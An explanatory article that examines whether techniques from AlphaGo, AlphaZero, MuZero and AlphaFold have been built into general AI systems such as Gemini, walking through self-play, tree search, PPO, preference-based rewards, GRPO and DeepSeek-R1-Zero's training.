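# Are techniques from game-playing and protein-folding AI being built into general AI systems?

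## What AlphaGo and AlphaFold were made of

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, built both. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, and in 2020 the second version of AlphaFold won an international prediction contest by a wide margin. Both are specialist systems, each built and trained for one kind of problem. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are general systems, in which a single model does many kinds of task without being retrained for each. Today that model is usually a large language model that also handles images and software tools.

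On the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the latest Gemini models "use some of the techniques we pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero". He did not specify in that sentence which techniques he meant. AlphaGo had four main parts, its successors dropped some of them, and AlphaFold worked quite differently, so checking the claim requires looking at each part separately.

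### AlphaGo, 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but there are too many possible games for any computer to go through them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives rough figures of 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess.

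A program can get around this with two shortcuts. It can look at only a few promising moves in each position, which requires a policy, a function that gives a probability to each possible next action. It can also stop looking ahead after a few moves and estimate who is winning, which requires a value function, a learned estimate of how likely the current state is to end in success. Dwarkesh's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, study cards based on a talk with Eric Jang, who trained his own Go programs, describes the policy as pruning the breadth of the search and the value function as pruning its depth.

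For decades, chess programs had used hand-written scoring rules instead of a learned value function, but nobody had good scoring rules for Go. The best Go programs before AlphaGo judged a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. This got them to strong amateur level, where they had been stuck for years, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). Experts in computer games expected the next step to take at least another decade.

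AlphaGo's first part was a policy network, a deep neural network trained to imitate strong human players rather than to win. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from games on an online Go server to predict the move the human player had made. On positions outside its training data, it predicted correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. The team also trained a much simpler policy that was right only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

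Next came self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself. The team made a copy of the policy network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward, a number that measures how well a learning system has done, was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then made the network's moves in that game slightly more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. This very simple form of reinforcement learning encourages bad moves in a won game as much as good ones, and these errors average out only over a great many games. The new policy beat the imitation policy in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

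The value network was harder to train. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the eventual winner from positions in human games, and it memorised the games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same label, so the network could do well by recognising the game instead of evaluating the position. Its error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new games. The team then had the self-play policy play 30 million new games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. After this, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

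Monte Carlo tree search put the pieces together at each move of a real game. The program builds a branching tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations, each of which goes like this:

1. Starting from the current position, walk down the tree, at each step choosing a move by a rule that favours good results so far, a high probability from the policy network and few earlier visits.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, use the policy network to give probabilities to the possible next moves there.
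3. Score the new position twice, once with the value network and once by playing a fast game to the end with the crude policy, and average the two scores.
4. Pass that score back up the path, updating the running average of every move along it.

Early in the search, the policy network's move probabilities largely determine which moves the program explores. As visits accumulate, the results of the search become the main guide. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

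Silver and colleagues reported in 2016 that AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy trained on human games than with the stronger policy from self-play. They guessed that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The finished program therefore did not use the self-play policy to guide its search. That policy instead generated the games from which the value network learned to judge where moves led. Human games were thus more than a starting point for AlphaGo's training, because the policy learned from them determined which moves the search considered first.

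The combination was far stronger than earlier Go programs. In the team's tournament, AlphaGo running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol four games to one in a match that ended on 15 March 2016. Plaat records that it also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017.

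Most of these parts were older than AlphaGo. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006. Silver and colleagues cited a learning rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992 for the self-play stage, and several groups had already trained networks to predict expert moves. The team claimed novelty for deep networks that could choose moves and evaluate positions well in Go, the way of training them, and the search that combined them. A later system's use of reinforcement learning is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that anything in it came from AlphaGo.

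### What the successors dropped

*MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) includes a chart showing that AlphaGo's successors needed fewer inputs over the next few years. AlphaGo needed human games, specialist knowledge and the rules of Go, while the last program in the chart needed none of the three.

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a program that used no human games. It started from completely random play and learned only from games against itself. It had one network instead of two, with one output for the policy and one for the value, and it did not play fast games to the end to score positions, as AlphaGo had. Its only input was the stones on the board. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

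AlphaGo Zero could drop the human data because it used tree search in training as well as in play. AlphaGo used search after training, to pick better moves during a game. AlphaGo Zero also searched at every move of its training games, and its network learned to predict how the search had divided its visits among the moves and who eventually won. A search that uses the network usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network could improve by learning to match the search. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Training a network to reproduce the output of a stronger model or of a search is called distillation. It also gives the network more specific feedback than rewarding whole games does, because the network receives a suggested improvement at each position, whatever the result of the game.

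In December 2017, AlphaZero extended the approach beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one method with almost identical settings to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), giving it only the rules of each. The method had to drop AlphaGo Zero's assumptions that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, which is true of Go but not of chess, and that every game has a winner, since many chess games are draws. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to Stockfish, the chess program that had won the main computer championship the year before, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

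"General" in that title refers to the algorithm, which used the same procedure to learn three games. The team trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. AlphaZero was therefore a general method for making specialist systems, rather than one model that could do many things. Each training run also took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and another 64 training the network.

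The last item on the list was the rules. AlphaZero's search needed a perfect simulator to compute the exact board position after each move it considered. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced that simulator with a learned one. MuZero converts its observations into an internal summary, a list of numbers, and learns to update this summary for any action it might take. The summary is trained only to support accurate predictions of the policy, the value and the immediate reward, so it doesn't have to resemble the board. The search runs entirely on these summaries.

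MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and in 2019 set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where no simple set of rules was available for planning. More planning time helped a great deal in Go, but in Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. The team suggested that this may be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

"Without rules" is a slight overstatement, as Schrittwieser and colleagues make clear in an appendix. MuZero's search did not use a copy of the rules, but the real game still supplied the legal moves in the current position, though not in the imagined ones further down the tree. The real game also had to run throughout training to provide new observations and the score. Like every program in the series, MuZero needed an environment to play in and a reliable reward.

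### AlphaFold 2, 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported that the structures of around 100,000 proteins were known at the time, compared with billions of known sequences.

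AlphaFold 2 takes in the protein's own sequence, a set of related sequences from other organisms lined up position by position, and the structures of a few similar proteins where these exist. The related sequences provide most of the information about the structure. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to mutate together across many species, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein, because a change in one has to be compatible with the other. A deep network built around attention, which lets each part of the input draw on any other part, finds these patterns. A second stage turns them into three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms, and the network then feeds its output back in as input a few times to refine it. Accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences.

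AlphaFold 2 competed in 2020 in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of smell and taste receptors, gives the contest's overall scores as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

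Jumper and colleagues trained the network to do all this using experimentally solved structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, adjusting it to bring its predicted atoms closer to their true positions. They then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions in which it was most confident, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the real structures. This step is another case of distillation, because the new network learned partly from the first one's predictions. It differs from self-play in that there is no opponent and nothing to win.

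AlphaFold 2's training used no self-play, no tree search and no game-style reinforcement learning. The nearest thing to a search came at the end, when the team ran five trained versions of the network on each protein and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score. The AlphaGo and AlphaFold families both use deep networks but have little else in common technically. This is easy to miss, partly because Hassabis and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, both co-wrote the AlphaFold paper. In 2017 Silver and Hassabis had named protein folding as a problem to which techniques "similar" to AlphaGo Zero's might apply, but DeepMind went on to solve it with different methods.

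### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more, a probability of coming next. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In game-playing terms, the network is a policy, the text so far is the position and the next token is the move.

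Developers make a general language model in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token in a body of text that typically runs to trillions of tokens. To do this well across encyclopaedias, computer code and arguments on web forums, the network has to learn a lot about what the text describes. Pretraining closely resembles the first stage of AlphaGo, in which a network learned to predict human players' moves. AlphaGo Zero dropped that stage, and the games programs improved as they gave up human data. General language models still depend on more human data than any Go program used.

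A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and carry out requests. Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good answers. They then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score may come from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer. It may instead come from an automatic check, such as comparing a calculation with the known answer or running tests on code, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. The rules of Go determine who won and so provide the reward, but for most of what people ask of a language model, someone has to construct one.

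Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can work out a partial result, use it a few lines later, detect a mistake and start again. This is a little like search, but in ordinary use the model writes one continuous line of text, and no program keeps a tree of alternatives with visit counts or decides which branch to extend.

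The table compares the parts. The language-model column describes the basic recipe, and individual developers add much to it that they do not publish.

| | AlphaGo and its successors | AlphaFold 2 | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Board position; in MuZero also video-game screens | Protein sequence, related sequences, some known structures | Text, often images as well |
| Output | Move probabilities and an estimate of the result | Atom coordinates and a confidence score | Probabilities for the next token |
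| Learns first from | Human games in AlphaGo; self-play in the later programs | Experimentally solved structures | Very large amounts of human text |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, with the game's result or score as reward | No | Yes, in post-training |
| Self-play | Yes in the board games | No | Not in the basic recipe |
| Value function | Yes, in training and in play | No | In some training methods; not in ordinary use |
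| Tree search | Yes, at each move | No | Not in ordinary use |

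## What the claim says, and what would count as integration

Hassabis first linked Gemini to AlphaGo as a plan, before Gemini was released, and over three years he came to describe the link as something already happening. In June 2023, while the first Gemini model was still in training, he told Wired that it would combine some of the strengths of "AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. Slashdot's *Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*, an extract from the Wired article, lists planning and problem solving as abilities he hoped to add. Accounts of the interview differ on the techniques. TechSpot listed reinforcement learning and tree search, though without quoting him on either, and VentureBeat mentioned only reinforcement learning. A month earlier, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had included planning among the "future innovations"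 that Gemini's design would make possible.

In *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview from early 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis whether language models could have a tree search on top of them. Hassabis called the direction promising. He said his laboratory was working on "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms on top" of the large model, which would use the model's predictions to plan towards a goal, and that this was "kind of missing from our current large models". Google had already released the first Gemini, so by his own account it had come out without much of the planning he had talked about in 2023. He also expected an eventual artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work, to combine large models with planning search.

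In his March 2026 essay, Hassabis switched to the present tense, writing that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to reason across text, images, sound and video. That would be true even if Gemini's developers had trained it with reinforcement learning and taken nothing else from AlphaGo. He is more specific about AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, which he says combines language models with "AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search algorithms". He is vaguer about Deep Think, a Gemini mode for hard problems, crediting its olympiad mathematics results to an approach "inspired by AlphaGo" without specifying how much it borrowed. For AlphaEvolve, a program that looks for better algorithms, he only compares exploring computer code to looking for a move in Go. He also writes that combining Gemini with AlphaGo's search and planning "will prove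 to be critical for AGI", which suggests that the work is not finished.

Two other members of the AlphaGo team have given nearly opposite answers. Chris Maddison, now at the University of Toronto, thinks that language models differ from AlphaGo in some ways but rest on the same core technology, neural networks, as VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* reported. Thore Graepel argued in an essay for MIT Technology Review that language models lack the ability behind AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, sets out his reasoning. AlphaGo's policy network put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, but its search worked through thousands of branches and found that the move led to a good position. In Graepel's view, a chain of thought only runs the next-token predictor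 for longer and adds no separate mechanism like that search.

Maddison is talking about the networks and Graepel about the search, so both could be right, and "some of the techniques" is compatible with either view. Hassabis and Graepel also have a commercial interest in the answer, since Hassabis runs the laboratory that makes Gemini and Graepel has left it to found a company that will take a different approach to machine reasoning.

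### AlphaGo's descendants

Names are a poor guide to what came from AlphaGo, because DeepMind has given the prefix "Alpha" to systems that work in very different ways. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, sorts them into a family tree in her notes *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). The main line runs from AlphaGo through AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero to MuZero. DeepMind then used the general MuZero approach to compress YouTube videos and to allocate memory on computer chips, with gains of about 4% in each case. Another branch contains systems that adapt the AlphaGo recipe to a particular problem: AlphaChip for laying out chips, AlphaTensor for multiplying matrices, AlphaDev for sorting data and AlphaProof for olympiad mathematics. She puts the improvements on this branch at 5–30%.

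The systems in this tree are good evidence that AlphaGo's methods work outside games. But each system does one kind of task, so they don't show whether the methods also work inside a general system.

Dean leaves out AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve and AlphaCode, which writes programs for coding contests, saying "it does not seem" that they inherit their concepts from AlphaGo, despite their names. The published record supports her on AlphaFold, since AlphaFold 2's training involved no game-style reward. Some published reviews describe it differently. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) credits AlphaFold's success to "the ideas of AlphaZero", and *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) describes it as "prominently featuring reinforcement learning". The second review points to the way AlphaFold improves its predictions over repeated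 rounds. But AlphaFold 2 does this by feeding its output back in as input, which doesn't require acting in an environment or receiving a reward.

Hassabis has drawn a looser connection between AlphaGo and AlphaFold, calling both "hybrid systems" in an interview that CMSWire published, when asked about AI with a lot of hard-coded parts. Both combine learned networks with structure that people designed, but two teams can do that without either borrowing the other's method.

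AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because Hassabis lists it among the places where DeepMind applied AlphaGo's approach. The textbook *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts it with AlphaTensor, which used reinforcement learning designed for one mathematical problem. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the cycle repeats with the better programs, in imitation of biological evolution. Both systems have found new ways to multiply matrices by searching for solutions, but their search procedures differ, so Dean's placement looks right.

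### Five senses of integration

People who say that a general system has "integrated" a specialist technique may mean any of these:

1. The general system runs the same algorithm, in training or in use. For AlphaGo's tree search, this means the full procedure of guided simulations, although the "moves" could be steps of a proof instead of stones on a board.
2. Developers adapt an idea and change the procedure. They might have a model write several solutions and use a second model to pick one, having taken from AlphaGo the idea of evaluating alternatives before acting, but with no tree or visit counts. This is meaningful only if someone can say which idea survived the change.
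3. A specialist's outputs become training data. Google could train a Gemini model on some of the 200 million protein structures that AlphaFold has predicted, for instance. The model might then be able to recall or guess structures without containing any part of AlphaFold's network.
4. The general system calls a specialist as a tool. It sends a request to a separate program and reads the answer as new input. If someone disconnects the tool, the ability goes with it.
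5. Only staff, confidence or a brand name carry over. Hassabis told Patel that AlphaGo had inspired many people to think that such systems were ready to scale. This may well have changed what laboratories chose to fund, but it doesn't put any of AlphaGo's techniques into a language model.

Shared algorithms, adapted ideas and training data can all change the general model, while a tool call changes what people can do with it. Developers can also wrap a tree search around an unchanged language model, so that the product runs AlphaGo's algorithm but the model on its own does not.

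One of Graepel's complaints was that a language model keeps no explicit record of its beliefs that anyone could inspect. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at Toronto, replied that the same is true of people. Graepel answered that people reason well only with help, such as pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud said that giving language models similar tools should then be enough for real reasoning by Graepel's own definition. The exchange, which 机器之心 also reported, is partly about whether aids around a model count as part of the reasoning system.

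A resemblance between two systems does not establish that one was derived from the other, because both may use the same older method. For example, Dean identifies the learning rule in AlphaGo's self-play stage as REINFORCE, which a developer could as easily have taken from Williams's 1992 paper.

Two systems trained with reinforcement learning can also be less alike than the shared label suggests. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* contrasts two forms of it. In a simple form common for language models, training has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, a difficulty known as credit assignment. AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty by training on the results of a tree search. A language model trained in the simpler way is therefore closer to the self-play stage of the 2016 AlphaGo program than to its successors.

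A technique's descent from an earlier system is documented only if a paper, published code or a specific statement from the developers identifies both the method and its origin. AlphaProof's descent is well documented by this standard, since Hassabis names the algorithms and Dean independently places it in the same lineage. The phrase "inspired by AlphaGo" is weaker evidence because it gives the origin but not the method.

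### Three hard cases

Many developers train language models on human ratings, using a second network's estimate of what people prefer as the reward. Like AlphaGo, the model acts and receives a reward, but it has no opponent and needs no tree search. The reward is also much less clear-cut than a win at Go. Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind had used games partly because a reward is "extremely easy to specify" in them. Training on ratings therefore counts as an adapted idea at most, and only where the developers document the link to AlphaGo.

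SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is a weaker example of integration than it first appears. It is an agent that plays three-dimensional video games, with a Gemini model at its core. It learned first from recordings of people playing, and later from its own attempts at tasks that Gemini set and scored. Developers can train an agent in a video game without using any of AlphaGo's algorithms. SIMA 2 doesn't need an opponent, and it learns from a language model's judgement of its attempts instead of a final score. DeepMind also built a general model into a game-playing agent, whereas the claim is about building game-playing techniques into general systems.

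SIMA 2 still has some connection to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, because it also learns from its own play. In early 2024 Hassabis described the two older systems as "active learners", whose decisions affect what they learn from next, and suggested that newer systems could learn what their actions do in realistic game environments. SIMA 2 fits that description, so "adapted idea" seems a fair label, though "same algorithm" would go too far.

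A general model that gets a protein's structure from AlphaFold is easier to classify. This is a tool call, because the general model has to identify when a structure is needed, send the sequence and interpret the result, while AlphaFold makes the prediction. Hassabis gives this as an example of what the next generation of AI systems will need to be able to do. If developers later trained the model on the structures it had received, AlphaFold would also be a source of training data, but the model would still not contain AlphaFold's method.

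These distinctions matter for proposals to regulate specialist and general AI differently. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should block systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but let developers go on building powerful AI tools, including narrow ones. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The division he proposes is harder to maintain if the algorithms developed for specialist systems also improve general ones, because permitted research would then speed up the kind the policy is meant to prevent. Tool calls raise another problem, since a fairly modest general model with access to several strong specialists could do things that none of them could do alone.

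### What the laboratories disclose

Hassabis makes a similar distinction about publication. He told Patel that DeepMind had published AlphaGo and AlphaFold for the world to use, but that he had not heard a convincing account of how to stop people from using openly released general models for harm. Secrecy about general models makes his claim about Gemini hard to check. The AlphaGo paper reported how many positions the team used, how large the errors were and how often each version won. Google has published nothing as detailed about how it trained the latest Gemini models.

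Journalists and politicians have run into the same problem. In August 2025 Fortune reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over a delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The dispute was about safety reporting, not training methods, so it is only indirect evidence. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, wanted details of what was happening at the frontier, so he invited researchers from what he called "openish companies".

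Outside researchers have also tried to reconstruct undisclosed methods. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) offers a roadmap for reproducing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from the perspective of reinforcement learning, and cites the AlphaGo papers. Such work can make AlphaGo's methods look like a plausible way to build a model like o1, but it cannot establish that OpenAI used them.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from published experiments and from open models, whose developers release the trained network and sometimes describe in detail how they made it. Outsiders can use these to see what a technique does for a general system, and often what happens without it, but not whether Gemini uses the technique. They can't infer much from Google's silence either, because a company that keeps its training methods private would be silent whether it had used tree search successfully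 or never tried it.

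## Reinforcement learning: from winning games to training language models

Open publications document reinforcement learning in today's language models more fully than any other part of AlphaGo. They also show that it reached those models mainly through work other than AlphaGo. Researchers took learning rules that predate AlphaGo, improved them on video games and simulated robots, and then applied them to text.

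### From REINFORCE to PPO

The rules belong to a family called policy gradient methods. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a formula for how these methods change the network, which in simpler notation is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \text{average of}\;\; A(s,a) \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers. Their change, $\Delta\theta$, is proportional ($\propto$) to the average on the right, taken over a batch of experience. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action more likely. The advantage, $A(s,a)$, estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely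 if it is negative.

In REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, the advantage can be just the final result. Silver and colleagues used it for AlphaGo's self-play stage, on 10,000 batches of 128 games, or about 1.3 million games. On the first pass they used only the result, +1 or −1. On the second they subtracted the value network's estimate of the position as a baseline. A win then counts for much more from a poor position than from a nearly won one, which makes the learning signal less noisy. Self-play also got around a shortage of data. Zemel points out in *Lecture 16*, a Columbia University lecture on AlphaGo, that the human database held only 160,000 games, while a program can play itself for as long as computers are available. The same advantage appeals to developers of language models, which can write as many new answers as the developers have the means to score.

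REINFORCE uses each batch of experience for one adjustment and then discards it. Reusing a batch would save effort, but Schulman and colleagues found that this often made destructively large changes to the policy. Their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the change. It divides the new policy's probability of taking an action by the old policy's, and removes the incentive for further change once this ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy gave a good action a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain during training on that batch.

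The team tested PPO on seven simulated robots, each controlled by a tiny network with two layers of 64 units. They scored each variant on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. PPO averaged 0.82, while the variant that reused data without any limit averaged −0.39 because one robot ended up far worse than random. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than two other methods in 30, although one of those methods had the better final score in 28. OpenAI, where Schulman's team worked, used PPO to train the agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019.

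PPO came out of research on games, but not out of AlphaGo. Schulman and colleagues present it as a simpler alternative to a policy gradient method from 2015. They also describe a way of collecting experience popularized by a 2016 paper that David Silver of the AlphaGo team co-wrote. The two groups knew the same mathematics and read each other's work, but this is a weaker connection than a language model running AlphaGo's algorithm.

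### Learning what people prefer

PPO needs a reward, but a helpful answer doesn't come with a score as a game does. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to get a reward from human judgement, in experiments with Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward.

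OpenAI applied this to language in InstructGPT, a model it described in 2022. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, many developers then adopted its two stages, training on written examples followed by reinforcement learning. The second stage commonly uses PPO. InstructGPT's version also applied a small penalty at every token for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. Such a penalty is useful because a reward network is likely to misjudge text unlike any it was trained on, so a model that drifts far enough may produce bad text that scores well.

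This was the first reinforcement learning to reach large numbers of people through general systems. Its learning rule came from PPO, and its reward came from the work on human preferences. Researchers had first tried both methods on games and simulated robots.

### Checkable answers and GRPO

For some tasks, a program can check a model's answer and reward the model if it is correct, so developers don't have to guess what people would like. The most widely documented method for training on these verifiable rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its mathematics model DeepSeekMath.

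GRPO gets rid of PPO's value network. In a language model, that network is usually about as large as the model itself, and it has a difficult job. It has to predict from part of an answer whether the finished answer will be right, although a model that reasons at length often goes back on what it wrote earlier. With GRPO, the model instead writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question and a checker gives each one a reward. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

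$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, just as every move in a game got the same result in the first pass of AlphaGo's self-play stage. The group's mean serves as the baseline because it shows how well the model currently does on that question.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Training makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely, with each wrong answer weighted about a third as heavily as each right one. *OR Else* (2026),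 a paper on a variant of GRPO, notes that the advantage estimate depends on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight, as statisticians often do for small samples, would give +1.62 and −0.54.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is 0 for each answer. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a small constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the question, however long the answers were. The same happens if all eight are right. GRPO therefore depends on questions that the model gets right only some of the time. In Go, a program playing a recent copy of itself wins about half its games, so it gets both wins and losses without anyone having to choose the difficulty.

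Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making adjustments largest when almost all the answers in a group are right or almost all are wrong. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and if one in eight is wrong, it gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to leave out the division. Questions with only a few right answers would then count for less, though the model may learn the most from them.

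GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs fewer computing resources. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems with a fairly small model. PPO did much worse than GRPO with one of its settings at the usual value of 0.95, but nearly matched it when the setting was raised to 1.0. At 1.0, PPO scores each action by the reward that followed and uses the value network only as a baseline. At least in that experiment, estimating the value of half-finished answers did not help, although AlphaGo relied on similar estimates for unfinished games.

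### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero and described its training method. OpenAI had released o1 a few months earlier without publishing its method, so R1-Zero became the first open demonstration that reinforcement learning on checkable answers could produce long, effective reasoning in a large language model.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training on written examples because it hypothesized that imitating human reasoning might stop the model from finding better ways of its own. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using this format, and did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

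At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and DeepSeek used GRPO to adjust the model based on those 512 answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens through step 8,200, then raised the limit to 65,536, which produced a jump in both accuracy and answer length.

The main test was AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% before the training to 77.9% after it. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the final score to 86.7%. These figures come from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The January 2025 version gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%.

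The model may have seen the problems before. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from the pretraining data because they overlapped with test questions, but concedes that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Results from CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics contest, are better evidence because the contest took place after the pretraining data's cutoff date. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model with conventional post-training.

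The model's answers also got steadily longer, and words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became common after step 8,000. Nobody had rewarded these words directly. They presumably became more common because the model was right more often when it checked its work.

R1-Zero was a poor general assistant, though. It mixed Chinese and English within a single answer and was hard to read. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests in which another model does the judging, it scored 53.6. DeepSeek dealt with this in the full R1 model by adding several more stages:

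1. It trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The examples came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and other models had tidied up.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable questions again, with a small extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained on the mixture.
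4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable questions with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

R1 scored 92.3 on ArenaHard and 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, where it barely beat R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers had already produced nearly all of the mathematical skill, while the abilities that made R1 useful for ordinary requests came largely from the later stages. Training the model to imitate readable examples lowered its AIME score to 59.0%, but the score recovered in the next stage.

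### How much reinforcement learning goes into current models

R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 hours of H800 graphics processor time, which DeepSeek calculated would cost $202,000 to rent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts this at 3.75% of the computing used to pretrain the base model. In early 2025, reinforcement learning could therefore greatly improve a model's mathematics scores while taking up only a small part of the training budget.

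The same researchers also tried to make larger runs predictable, as pretraining already was. They fitted curves to the early part of a training run and used them to forecast the rest, and the forecast held up in a run of 100,000 processor-hours. They also found that different methods level off at different levels of performance, and that a method that looks better in a small run can turn out worse in a large one. Forecasting made it more reasonable to spend a lot of money on reinforcement learning, because a developer can abandon a bad method early.

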